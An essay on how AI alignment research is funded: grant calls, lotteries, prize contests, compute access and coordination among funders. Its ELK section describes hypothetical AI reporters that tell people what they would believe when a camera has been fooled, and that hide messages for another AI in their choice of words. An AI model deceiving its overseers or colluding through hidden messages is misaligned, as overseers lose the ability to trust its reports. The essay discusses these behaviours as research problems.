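The one-hour figure is plausible. The Astralis Foundation says the first application to its current AI policy call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, should take under an hour for someone who already has a project in mind. The 270-hour figure comes from *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett, Clarke and Graves, 2013), a survey of Australian medical researchers. The average proposal took 34 working days, and researchers who spent longer were no more likely to win funding. AISI's applicants probably spent much less time, because the application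 window was four weeks.

If applicants' time is valued at £50 an hour, the first row of the table comes to about £700,000, or 2.6% of the £27 million. The last row comes to £2.8 million, more than 10%. The short first stage saved applicants time worth roughly £2 million, but it also meant rejecting most of them on very little evidence. Unsuccessful applicants spent about 70% of the hours in the first row. Some of those hours will still have been useful, since planning a project can improve it even if the money comes from somewhere else.

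Applicants work harder on their proposals when the competition is stiffer, although the table treats their hours as fixed. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) analyzes this with a model in which each researcher has an idea of a certain value and chooses how much effort to put into the proposal. A better idea makes it easier to write a convincing proposal. Every researcher puts effort into writing, but the funder ranks the proposals and gives grants only to the best.

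When a funder can support only a few proposals, researchers with good ideas have to outdo others with equally good ideas. They put more effort into their proposals, but the ranking changes very little because their rivals do the same. Gross and Bergstrom found that the effort lost this way could be as large as the scientific value of the research the grants fund. It can exceed that value if researchers also want grants for promotion or prestige.

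One proposed remedy is a partial lottery, in which the funder rejects proposals below a certain standard and draws the winners at random from the rest. Suppose there are 60 grants, and a grant is worth 400 hours of effort to the 61st-best applicant and 200 hours to the 241st, who has a weaker idea. To get exactly 60 qualified proposals, the funder has to set a standard that takes just over 400 hours to reach, so the 60 winners together spend about 24,000 hours.

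Now the funder lowers the standard so that 240 people qualify, and picks 60 of them by lottery. Each has a one-in-four chance. That chance is worth only 50 hours of work to the 241st applicant, so a standard that takes just over 50 hours to meet keeps her out. The 240 applicants spend about 12,000 hours in total, half as much as before, and the funder makes the same number of grants. But the average winner has a weaker idea, because the lottery includes people further down the list.

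### Drawing lots

New Zealand's Health Research Council has chosen the winners of its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013, after reviewers have checked that the proposals qualify. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy, Clarke and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of the applicants. About 63% of respondents approved of the lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Support was higher among people who had won. Only 40% wanted lotteries for other kinds of grant.

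Most applicants said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their application. This counts against the prediction that lotteries save effort, although people's memories of their working hours are unreliable. Explorer Grants are also small enough that few people would have spent months applying even without a lottery.

A lottery might still be worth having in alignment for a different reason. If reviewers can't rank good proposals reliably, choosing among them at random loses little and makes it clear that luck played a part. AISI's panel could have funded the 30 proposals it was surest about, rejected the 20 weakest and drawn 30 winners from the remaining 51, giving each of those 51 a 59% chance. Applicants who lost the draw would have known that the panel considered their work good enough to fund. A draw would also create two similar groups, one with grants and one without, whose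 later work researchers could compare.

The usual objection to a draw is that a public body should be able to explain why it gave one person £500,000 and another nothing. It could honestly say that it couldn't tell them apart, but a minister might be reluctant to give that explanation. A better objection is that a few judges may be able to spot an exceptional proposal in the middle of the list, as Open Philanthropy believed Amodei had done. Letting each panel member choose one proposal to fund without a draw would meet that objection with little downside.

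A lottery at the final stage would not help the majority of applicants, who were rejected at the first stage. Drawing lots among all 800 EOIs would be a bad idea, because it would fund some that reviewers can recognise as weak. More time for first-stage review, and a second reader for doubtful cases, would probably help more applicants than any change to the final panel.

### Applications written with AI

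In *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (2025), NIH reported that one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, and that AI tools might have written some of the applications it was receiving in bulk. It limited each researcher to six applications a year and said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially developed.

The Alignment Project had fewer defences. Its application guidance has no rule on the use of AI. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) let people submit several expressions of interest (EOIs) if the ideas were distinct, and did not limit the number from one university. AISI has not reported how many of the 800 applicants used AI to write their forms or how many EOIs came from the same people, so nobody outside the institute can tell whether AI inflated the total.

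A current language model can easily fill in a 1,200-word form convincingly. This weakens the assumption in Gross and Bergstrom's model that people with better ideas find it easier to write good proposals. If a language model can make a poor idea sound as careful as a good one, screeners can learn very little from polished writing. They would then have to rely more on an applicant's earlier work, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. They could also talk to applicants, as Open Philanthropy did, but 800 calls of 15 minutes would take 200 hours, and AISI gave itself a week.

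AI may also have legitimate uses. With its help, a researcher in Nairobi or São Paulo who thinks clearly but writes awkward English can now submit a form that reads as well as one from Stanford. A ban would deny honest applicants this help and would be hard to enforce against the rest. A limit on applications per person is easier to check and directly addresses the harm NIH reported, which was the number of applications more than the quality of their prose.

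## Prizes that pay for finished work instead of proposals

A funder that can't trust a polished proposal can pay for results instead. In a prize contest, the funder publishes a problem and a deadline, entrants do the work at their own expense, and judges reward the entries they think best. Alignment researchers have organised several such contests since 2017, mostly with awards of $1,000 to $50,000.

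If an entry costs $2,000 in time and computing and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it is worth attempting for the money only if the prize is at least $10,000. If five people enter and one wins, the funder pays as much as it would for five $2,000 grants, but four entrants get nothing. A prize therefore saves money only if people also enter for other reasons, such as learning the subject or impressing a future employer. The funder is partly protected against failure, because it can keep the money if no entry is good enough.

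Prizes suit work that one person can finish in their spare time, that needs little computing and that judges can check. The Tübingen project, which employs five researchers for two years, would not suit a prize because few institutes could pay five salaries in the hope of winning. Checking is also difficult in alignment because researchers often disagree about what would count as success. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose researchers then included Paul Christiano, dealt with this by looking for cases where each idea it received would fail. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize instead tested each entry on a range of AI models.

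### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's contest concerned a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In one example, an AI uses camera footage of a diamond on a pedestal to predict what the camera will show next. It becomes so good at this that its internal calculations register a theft even when the thief has hacked the camera and the picture looks normal. The owner wants to train a second program, the reporter, to read those calculations and determine whether the diamond is still there.

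The owner can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two different kinds of reporter would get all of those right. A "direct translator" says what the first AI has worked out, while a "human simulator" says what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ when someone has fooled the camera, which is when the owner most needs the truth. Asking the reporter whether it is honest does not help because, as Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* illustrates, an AI that gives the answer people are most likely to believe will say yes.

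Entrants had to describe a way of training an honest reporter. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then looked for a counterexample, a conceivable situation in which the training would produce a dishonest one. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win $5,000 without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample already published. ARC offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea was promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea.

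One entrant, Sam Marks, imagined a series of attempted thefts. In each, the robber puts a screen showing a film of the untouched room in front of the camera, and each time the screen goes up faster. By the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so the video shows nothing unusual. A direct translator would describe the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, while a human simulator would suddenly change its answer. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little.

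ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

A more popular approach was to reward the reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task. A dishonest reporter could pass this test by hiding messages for the other AI in its choice of words. Proposals that failed in this way received only an honourable mention. ARC gave prizes to entrants who blocked the trick, for example by allowing only a small set of possible answers. To find a flaw in their proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its messages in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

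*ELK prize results* reports that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, and their number and quality surprised it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. The results list 16 individuals or teams under the idea of helping another AI.

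A grantmaker that received 16 similar proposals would probably fund one or two of them. ARC had promised to pay for any entry that met its standard, so it paid for much the same idea many times. This was partly deliberate, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. People who independently reach an idea that specialists also had are promising recruits, even if repeated versions of it add little to the research.

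Applying the counterexample rule still required judgment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected that it had made plenty of mistakes but did not plan to correct them. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports awards to 8 of the first 25 entrants, or almost a third, whereas only about a sixth of all proposals won a full prize. Later entries may have been weaker, and the rules also required them to overcome any counterexamples ARC had added since the start.

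### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, and larger models trained on more data are generally more capable. A team based at New York University wanted to find tasks on which larger models do worse, because it thought such tasks could reveal where training encourages behaviour that people do not want. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* presented the search as an unusually concrete problem for newcomers to alignment.

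The contest ran from 27 June to 27 October 2022. Entrants submitted at least 300 test questions, graphs of how models of different sizes answered them, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers then ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. This was a good safeguard because entrants could have picked questions that happened to confuse one company's models, but they could not pick questions this way for models that only the organisers could test. First-round entrants received feedback and could try again in the second round.

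*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports 99 submissions and 11 winners, each of whom received a third prize of $5,000. The organisers did not award the $100,000 grand prize or any of the five $20,000 second prizes, so they paid out $55,000 of the $250,000 they had advertised. Many tasks showed inverse scaling clearly but did not show that it would cause serious real-world harm.

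Google researchers soon tested the winning tasks on the company's PaLM models, the largest of which took about five times as much computing to train as any model in the contest. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that performance still fell steadily as the PaLM models got larger on only four of the 11 tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout.

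| Task | What the model should do | Typical mistake | PaLM as it gets larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Give 4 as the first digit of π after an instruction to redefine π as 462 | Answers 3 | Gets worse |
| Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", as instructed | Writes "fonder" | Gets worse, then partly recovers |
| Hindsight Neglect | Call a bad bet a mistake even if it paid off | Judges the bet by its outcome | Gets worse, then much better |
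| Repetitive Algebra | Solve a simple equation | Copies the answer to the previous question | Gets better |

Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier, misleading task. One question is whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. A small model answers at random. A medium-sized one associates "beagle" with "dog", doesn't account for the "not" and confidently gives the wrong answer. A large enough model also takes the "not" into account. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

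The reversal did not mean that larger models had solved the tasks. Wei and colleagues note that the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did well on Hindsight Neglect but poorly on Memo Trap. On another task, which tested whether models obey instructions hidden in text they are supposed to copy, some models improved with size at first and then got worse. These results are for models from 2022 and early 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

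A commenter on the forum version of *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners* saw "a cautionary lesson in extrapolation" in the results but thought them otherwise unimportant. That lesson seems more valuable than the comment implies, because developers often study small models to predict how larger ones will behave. The lesson also depended on the organisers publishing the winning questions, which let another company test them on models that no entrant could use.

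After publication, readers found weaknesses in the winning entries too. In the comments on *Inverse Scaling Prize: Second Round Winners*, one reader observed that the correct answer to one logic task always seemed to be yes, so a model could get full marks by always answering yes. Another found that a model stopped failing the hidden-instruction task if the last input began with a lower-case letter.

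### Other contests

The AI Alignment Prize, an earlier contest that ran from 2017 to 2019 and accepted work on alignment in general, drew fewer entries each round. The first round received more than 40, and Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, declared it a success and tripled the planned $5,000 in prizes. Later rounds attracted 37, 12 and 10 entries, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, which attributes the contest's limits to a lack of prestige and the time it took to run.

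The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, later used $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences to run SafeBench, a competition for new tests of AI risks. It awarded three first prizes of $50,000 each and five smaller prizes. Tests suit a prize because judges can run them on existing models before choosing winners.

OpenAI's 2025 contest to find faults in its open-weight model gpt-oss drew more than 600 submissions, according to Nils Durner, a participant. Fifteen teams from among the winners and honourable mentions later presented their work.

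A funder can also reward work that nobody submitted. Open Philanthropy's contest for essays challenging its views on AI received 135 entries. When it announced the winners, it gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament the institute had already completed. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute. Nobody spends time entering a prize like this, but only people whose work the funder already knows can win it.

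### The cost of a result

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Money awarded | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | About 99 | 17 | About $50,000 | About $2,900 |
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | 56, including honourable mentions | $274,000 | About $4,900 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | $5,000 |
| SafeBench | No figure | 8 | Up to $250,000 | Up to about $31,000 |

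These awards are much smaller than the Alignment Project's average grant of up to £450,000, but that grant pays for months of several people's time, so cost per hour of work is a fairer comparison. If every entry took 25 hours, ARC paid about $56 an hour, counting the entries that won nothing, and the Inverse Scaling organisers paid about $22. ARC's contest was not obviously a bargain, because it paid about as much as a modest salary would have, though it distributed the money very unevenly.

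The prize money also excludes much of the cost of running the contest. McKenzie and colleagues thank 17 volunteer reviewers, DeepMind staff who ran the tests on DeepMind's models, and OpenAI for free use of its models. A contest that lacked such help would have to pay for these services or go without the checks that made the results credible.

About 72% of the ELK proposals and 89% of the Inverse Scaling entries won no money, so most entrants worked unpaid. Unsuccessful grant applicants lose time too, but contest entrants spend theirs doing research rather than describing it. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one entrant said they had spent a lot of time in "blind alleys" but had learned some basics of machine learning. Other researchers learn less from the failures, because ARC did not publish all the entries and left people to post their own.

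### Who can afford to enter

For a newcomer, a contest removes most of the obstacles in a grant call. The Kenyan doctoral student who could join an Alignment Project proposal only as a collaborator could have entered either 2022 contest alone, without an employer or publications. One winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize is listed in the results only as "The Floating Droid". The prize's team also invited philosophers and linguists to take part and designed its tools for people new to machine learning.

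ARC answered basic questions in public and offered to comment on rough outlines. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a forum post encouraging people to enter, argued that newcomers would find it easier to make one move in a game, with examples to follow, than to take on a huge open problem.

The money also goes further in a poorer country. The average ELK proposal earned about $1,400, while a student who could otherwise earn $5 an hour would have given up only $125 in wages to spend 25 hours on one. But the student would still have had about a 70% chance of earning nothing, and someone who needs the $125 for rent can't take that risk. Even people with jobs had trouble finding time. One commenter on the forum version of *Prizes for ELK proposals* preferred to spread the work over several weeks because of other commitments. Neither contest's results list entrants' countries, so they don't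 show whether the open rules attracted people from poorer ones.

A small payment to everyone who submits a serious outline would reduce this problem. Payments of $200 would have added less than $40,000 to the cost of the ELK contest, but they would also have attracted people who wanted only the money.

### Are the judges too free to say no?

Critics can object that organisers set the problem, decide what counts as success and keep the money if they are disappointed. The Inverse Scaling organisers advertised a $100,000 prize, but none of the entrants won it. Entrants also relied on the money still being available when the contest ended. The call named the Future Fund as the source of the prizes, but McKenzie and colleagues credit Open Philanthropy. A grantee with a signed agreement and regular payments has a much lower risk of going unpaid.

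The organisers had good reason to withhold the $100,000 grand prize. They had published their criteria in advance, and awarding it to a task that did not meet them would have misled other researchers about the task's importance. They also gave 11 third prizes, though they had planned at most ten, and made the winners co-authors of the paper, which may be worth more than the $5,000 prize to someone starting a career.

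Future contests face a harder problem because language models can now produce so many entries. An entrant could generate dozens of ELK proposals in an afternoon, and ARC would need an expert to find the flaw in each. The Inverse Scaling organisers could have rejected most bad entries by running the questions on a few models, so contests with an automatic test should cope much better than those that depend on expert readers.

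## Problems of coordination between projects, funders and calls

Unlike a prize, a grant pays for work that has yet to begin. Over the following months, the university has to hire people, AI developers release new models or hold them back, and the funder may change its plans. Nobody controls all of this, so even a well-chosen project can go wrong.

### Starting before the staff arrive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected teams in the Alignment Project to start work about two weeks after signing a grant agreement. Some teams would first have to hire a postdoctoral researcher, which usually takes a university months. The university has to advertise the job and interview candidates, and the person it chooses may have to serve a notice period or wait for a visa.

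Suppose a university signs on 1 December, the project starts in mid-December and the new researcher arrives five months later, in mid-May. A six-month project would end in mid-June, leaving her one month to work on it, while a two-year project would leave her 19 months.

Project length matters a great deal, and applicants could easily misunderstand what length AISI wanted. At a webinar in August 2025, an applicant objected that recruitment would eat into a project of "4-18" months, a range that matched neither of AISI's recommendations (4 to 6 months for its own grants, 6 to 24 for the wider programme). AISI answered the point about recruitment but did not correct the range. Anyone who planned for 18 months would have asked for six months less than the programme's recommended maximum.

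AISI's answer on recruitment was sensible. It preferred the two-week start but didn't require it, and a team could ask to begin as late as March 2026 if it explained why. Teams could also include the hiring period in their timeline, and AISI would not reject a strong proposal just because it needed new staff. Project lengths were flexible too, since the British government is funding the Tübingen project for two years, four times the longest period AISI recommended for its own grants.

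A later start costs the funder little, because it pays only for completed work. Doctoral students are harder for the university to fund than postdocs, because the UK AI Security Institute would pay for a student's work on the project but not for a full four-year doctorate. A university that admits a student on a two-year grant has to find funding for the other two years itself, and would be wise to secure it before making the offer.

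Short projects with quick starts suit teams that already employ the people they need, such as an economics professor who would use the grant to pay for part of her own time. A new lecturer with no group would have to hire first, although AISI did say that new faculty could delay their start while they hired. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy instead offered start-up packages for new academic laboratories, including to people still looking for a faculty job, and general support for existing research organisations, which can keep staff between projects. Both kinds of grant require the funder to trust a person or an organisation while knowing less about the work, so they would be hard to combine with milestones agreed in advance.

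### Two years of work in a fast-moving field

In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling about every four months. The table shows the effect of this rate on a system that can complete one-hour tasks when a project starts. The last column assumes progress is half as fast.

| Length of project | Doublings, at one every four months | Task length at the end | Task length at the end, at one doubling every eight months |
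|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 2 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 hours | 8 hours |

Ideas also start to become outdated before the project begins. More than five months passed between the Alignment Project's deadline for expressions of interest and its public announcement of the winners, which is longer than one doubling period at the faster rate.

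The 64-hour estimate supports only limited conclusions, because it extends a recent trend for two years and measures performance on well-defined tasks. Being able to do tasks 64 times as long does not make a model 64 times as deceptive or as hard to oversee. But a researcher who plans a two-year project around one model's weaknesses should expect those weaknesses to have changed by the end.

Measurements go out of date faster than other research outputs. If a team spends a year measuring how often the best available model tricks its human raters, few people will still be using that model when the result is published. The test itself may last longer, since others can run it on newer models, unless it is too easy for those models or they recognise it. A project therefore has more lasting value if it delivers a reusable test rather than just a score.

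Work that AI systems will soon do cheaply also loses value, as ARIA concluded when it cancelled its £18 million competition. The same problem can occur within a single grant. Suppose a team budgets £150,000 for a programmer over two years, and coding agents can do most of the programmer's work by the second year. The team would do better to spend much of the remaining money on computing, but it needs the funder's agreement to change the budget.

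In one sense, mathematical results hardly go out of date, because a correct proof stays correct. The economists Bergemann and Morris study what an AI system should remember and forget, and their theory does not depend on which model is newest. It could still become irrelevant if developers build systems that violate its assumptions.

Many projects depend only partly on the design of current models. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Silverstein and Ganguli's project at Stanford uses a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The mathematics would still apply after several generations of models. The team will also test a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. That work matters only as long as developers use transformers.

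Theoretical research has a different timing problem: its results may arrive too late. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to produce usable techniques, but gave three circumstances in which it might still help: AI systems could take many years to become dangerously capable, society could decide to slow their development, or AI assistants could speed up the research itself. At four months per doubling, the first circumstance looks less likely than it did in early 2025, so the case for slow theoretical projects depends more on the other two.

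The third is the basis of Resolution, a non-profit that members of AISI's alignment team founded in 2026 with researchers from Timaeus. Timaeus applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Resolution's founders think automated alignment research may have become possible, because coding agents have improved rapidly since late 2025 and frontier models have begun to make progress in research mathematics. They plan to have AI systems run experiments and do informal mathematics, while people choose the problems and check the results.

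They are not confident that this will work in time, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. Current models lack the judgment to know which theorems are worth proving or which experiments are worth running. They also make mistakes, some of which are very hard to catch when the research depends on judgment. Resolution hopes that theory and experiment will each filter out errors the other misses.

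If the founders are right, an outside grant that pays someone to write routine code for a year would be poor value, while one that pays a mathematician to find a better definition of the problem, or to check what an AI system claims to have proved, could be worth more than before. Resolution itself says that successful automation would raise the value of new ideas. A call for that situation would probably offer smaller salary budgets, much larger computing budgets and shorter first stages, with more money for teams whose early results held up.

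### Computing power without the newest models

According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Alignment Project offers credits for cloud computing and for APIs, which let outsiders send questions to a model and receive its answers. The two kinds of credit support different research, and neither gives a team everything that a developer's own staff can have.

| What the team can use | What it can study | What remains out of reach |
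|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing and an open-weight model | The model's internal calculations and the effects of retraining it | Models whose developers keep the weights private |
| API credits | The behaviour of the newest models on public sale | Their internals, and models not yet released |
| Full access inside a developer | Internals and large-scale training of the newest models | Questions the developer does not want to pursue |

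A team building a lie detector for AI needs to read a model's internal calculations. It can build the detector on an open-weight model, but cannot confirm that it works on the most capable private one. A team studying how models respond to pressure from users is less limited, because it only needs to see the model's answers.

Applicants also had to plan without knowing how Amazon's compute credits would be allocated. The UK AI Security Institute told them that the programme had a "substantial compute budget" and that they could request dedicated hardware if security required it, but it left the details of the credits for later. Theorists could ignore this uncertainty, but it made planning harder for teams that wanted to run large experiments.

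Money for computing has since become much easier to find in the UK. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to British AI safety research, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) names Imperial College London as a beneficiary. The pledge averages $50 million a year, or about £37 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, which is more than the £27 million of the project's entire first round.

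NVIDIA is giving computing capacity rather than grant money, so a university still has to pay the researchers who will use it. The university also can't use the chips to look inside a model that another company keeps private. To make full use of the pledge, a funder could run a call for salaries alone and let the winners use NVIDIA's computing capacity.

Access to models may also be getting harder. Resolution expects developers to keep some of the most advanced models from wide release for significant periods. It thinks developers may refuse to share them with outside groups that have not invested heavily in security, and that developers may sometimes not be free to decide alone who gets access. This kind of security is expensive for a small team. At a hypothetical £600,000 a year, a team of five would pay £120,000 per researcher, while an organisation of 60 would pay £10,000. A total cost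 anywhere near £600,000 would exceed the average Alignment Project grant.

Resolution uses this argument to justify its own size, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. The economic argument still seems right, but it doesn't require everyone to work for the same employer. A funder could pay for one secure facility and let all its grantees use it, as astronomers share a telescope. AISI might be a natural host because it offers its own staff priority access to leading models, but that access isn't on its list of what grantees receive, which includes credits and expert advice.

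People disagree about how much this limits outside researchers, and Geoffrey Irving has changed his mind about it. Before he joined AISI from Google DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI developer. In *Reflections on AISI*, written as he prepared to leave the institute, he called this "a bad take". He still thinks some work goes most smoothly inside a company, such as experiments that need full-scale reinforcement learning or complete access to the internals of the most capable models. But he argues that people in companies come to treat this work as the important part of safety research, so their efforts cover a narrow range of strategies.

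Irving was about to found an independent organisation when he wrote this, and he became Resolution's leader. His argument still fits the topics the Alignment Project chose. Game theorists and complexity theorists need very little access to models, so the call suited them unusually well, but it offered less to researchers whose experiments needed access to the internals of the newest models.

### One team, several calls

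Research teams have good reason to apply to every funder, and the more funders agree about which proposals are good, the more they need to tell one another what they are funding. Suppose 100 teams each apply to four funders, and each application has an independent 10% chance of success. The funders would make about 40 offers to about 34 different teams, so only about six offers would go to teams that already had one. If the four funders instead judged applications identically, the same ten teams would receive all 40 offers and the other 90 would get nothing.

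A team that receives more than one offer can sometimes use them all, for example by spending one grant on theory and another on experiments. Problems arise when two funders pay for the same hours of work, or when a team declines an offer too late for the money to go to someone else. Open Philanthropy invited researchers to apply even if they weren't sure they would accept a grant, which helped it measure demand but must have made refusals more likely.

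The UK AI Security Institute allowed grantees to combine its money with grants from elsewhere if they declared the other grants. Anyone who won more than one of its own grants had to show they had the time and resources to run the projects at the same time. These rules help prevent double payment, but they rely on applicants' honesty and deal with the problem only after another funder has made an offer.

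The UK AI Security Institute asked applicants to its Challenge Fund for research that would not happen without its money. A team with other applications pending could not know whether its project met this condition.

Funders have done more to direct applicants to the right call than to compare applications. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) encouraged people who had been rejected from its two earlier programmes to submit the same research to the Alignment Project. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy listed six programmes run by other organisations, three of them at AISI, and gave an address where other grantmakers could ask to be included. This takes almost no effort and helps newcomers, who are the least likely to know where else to look. It also leads more people to apply to several calls, which is fine as long as funders can see that they have done so.

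Pooling the money solves part of the problem, because applicants can reach sixteen backers with one form, but it does not cover calls outside the pool. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences support both the Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund, so they could notice overlaps if someone there compared the two lists.

The easiest information for funders to share is which projects they have funded. AISI lists its grantees, and the Frontier Model Forum gives the titles of the 11 projects in its latest group. Two of them concern networks of AI agents, one at the University of Toronto and one at the Institute for Decentralized AI. Google DeepMind and its partners devoted a call to the same subject in 2026, and their reviewers could use those titles to check whether a proposal was new. Some repetition would be healthy in a field where few researchers try to reproduce one another's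 results, but funders should choose it deliberately.

Lists of awards leave out rejected proposals, which could be more useful to other funders. If AISI's reviewers thought a proposal was excellent but too expensive, another funder would want to know about it. Applicants could tick a box on the form to let a funder share their proposal and its scores with others. But one panel's mistake could then hurt the applicant's chances with every other funder, so it would be safer to share the proposals without the scores.

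Funders can also compete for the same people without receiving the same proposal. Resolution says that alignment funding is partly held back by a shortage of experienced researchers who can help found organisations, and admits that its own hiring may make the shortage worse. It does not plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring. If several large organisations did the same, small grants could become the main way into the field for younger researchers, while fewer senior people would be free to supervise them.

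### Following sixty projects at once

The amount of supervision in the Alignment Project varies with the length and cost of each grant. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), it typically includes a monthly call with the Research Sponsor and financial and other progress measures that both sides agree in advance. AISI does not require visits, but a Sponsor may arrange in-person meetings. At the end, the team submits a report on its findings and whatever it has produced, such as papers, code, experiments or a prototype.

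A team that expects to finish late has to warn AISI. If it can't finish at all, AISI reviews the case and may end the funding or ask for part of the money back, unless the team has a valid reason. Discovering that the idea was wrong ought to count as a valid reason, because a team that fears having to repay might otherwise continue with an approach it no longer believes in.

The monthly calls take little staff time. If each call took an hour, plus an hour of preparation, 60 projects would need 120 hours a month. That is slightly less than one full-time job, or a few hours per Sponsor when divided among many. The calls provide far more contact than the quarterly email OpenAI asked of its grantees, and they let AISI find out early when something goes wrong.

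The monthly call is also a good time to ask whether a new model has made the rest of the project pointless. However, the payment system can discourage teams from changing course, because a team that abandons an outdated experiment may miss the milestone attached to it and lose a payment. Sponsors could avoid this by agreeing a new milestone with the team during the monthly call, and funders in this field should give them that power when designing a funding call.

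Conversations between a team and its Sponsor do not put teams in touch with one another. This matters because the usefulness of results in one discipline can depend on results in another. A game theorist may prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate between two AI systems. If a learning theorist can show that ordinary training never finds that strategy, the first result has little practical value, and both researchers would want to know this early. Resolution gives this combination of results as an example of what it hopes to achieve by bringing different kinds of theorist together.

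Sixty projects make 1,770 possible pairs. Sponsors might spot some of the useful pairs, but a Sponsor who follows two or three projects sees only a few. AISI promised grantees an expert to discuss their ideas with, but did not mention meetings among grantees in its answers to applicants. It had offered more with its earlier Systemic AI Safety grants, including access to a community of experts on AI and particular industries, according to *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at the University of Cambridge.

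Resolution's founders think occasional contact is too slow. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will have only six exchanges, while a single organisation can have one every day. The founders therefore want to put researchers in the same building, though each research director would keep control of their own team's direction and hiring. Sixty teams in eight countries can't share a building, but a shared mailing list and a workshop every two months would triple the number of exchanges for very little money. The teams would also avoid all hearing the same opinions every day, which may happen in a single organisation.

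### When the next round does not come

In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round of the Alignment Project. By August the UK AI Security Institute had all but ruled out holding it that year. The institute gave no reason for the change and referred researchers to its page on other grants.

The people most affected were probably applicants who had narrowly missed the first round and accepted AISI's invitation to revise their proposals. They might have spent the spring producing new results for an application, turned down other work, or persuaded a promising student to wait. Current grantees still have their agreements, but they can't count on a second round to continue a successful project. AISI had said only that extra money for existing projects might be available.

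One possible explanation is that the people who ran the programme left. Irving was moving back to California for family reasons and would stay on as an adviser to AISI. Another of Resolution's founders led the Alignment Project's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the alignment team, is also a founder, and more of the team's researchers are joining. The first round depended on specialists to read hundreds of proposals and coach 101 applicants, so losing several of them would make it hard to repeat.

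This is only a guess, because neither AISI nor Resolution has connected the departures with the missing round. The reason may instead be a lack of money, if the first round used up the £27 million. (Resolution and MATS both call it a £30 million project, which could be rounding or later contributions.) The departures could also affect projects already under way, since grantees will have had to explain their projects to someone new if their Research Sponsor was among those who left.

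When AISI offered its Systemic AI Safety grants of £200,000 over 12 months, it planned to follow them with larger awards in later rounds, C2D3 reported. The larger awards came through the Alignment Project instead, which had a different subject. This helped alignment researchers, but those studying the effects of AI on hospitals or power grids could not simply apply again with the next stage of their projects.

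OpenAI's call lost the team behind it even sooner, when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after applications for the Fast Grants closed. Payment in advance gives projects some protection against such changes at the funder. OpenAI aimed to pay soon after approval, so most grantees with one-year grants should already have had their money. Longer grants with annual payments were more exposed, since the second payment would fall due after the people who had chosen the project were gone.

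OpenAI's later grant to the Alignment Project avoided this risk. Business Today reported that AISI oversees the programme, so a reorganisation at OpenAI need not interrupt supervision of the projects. The grantees instead depend on AISI, which has also lost senior staff.

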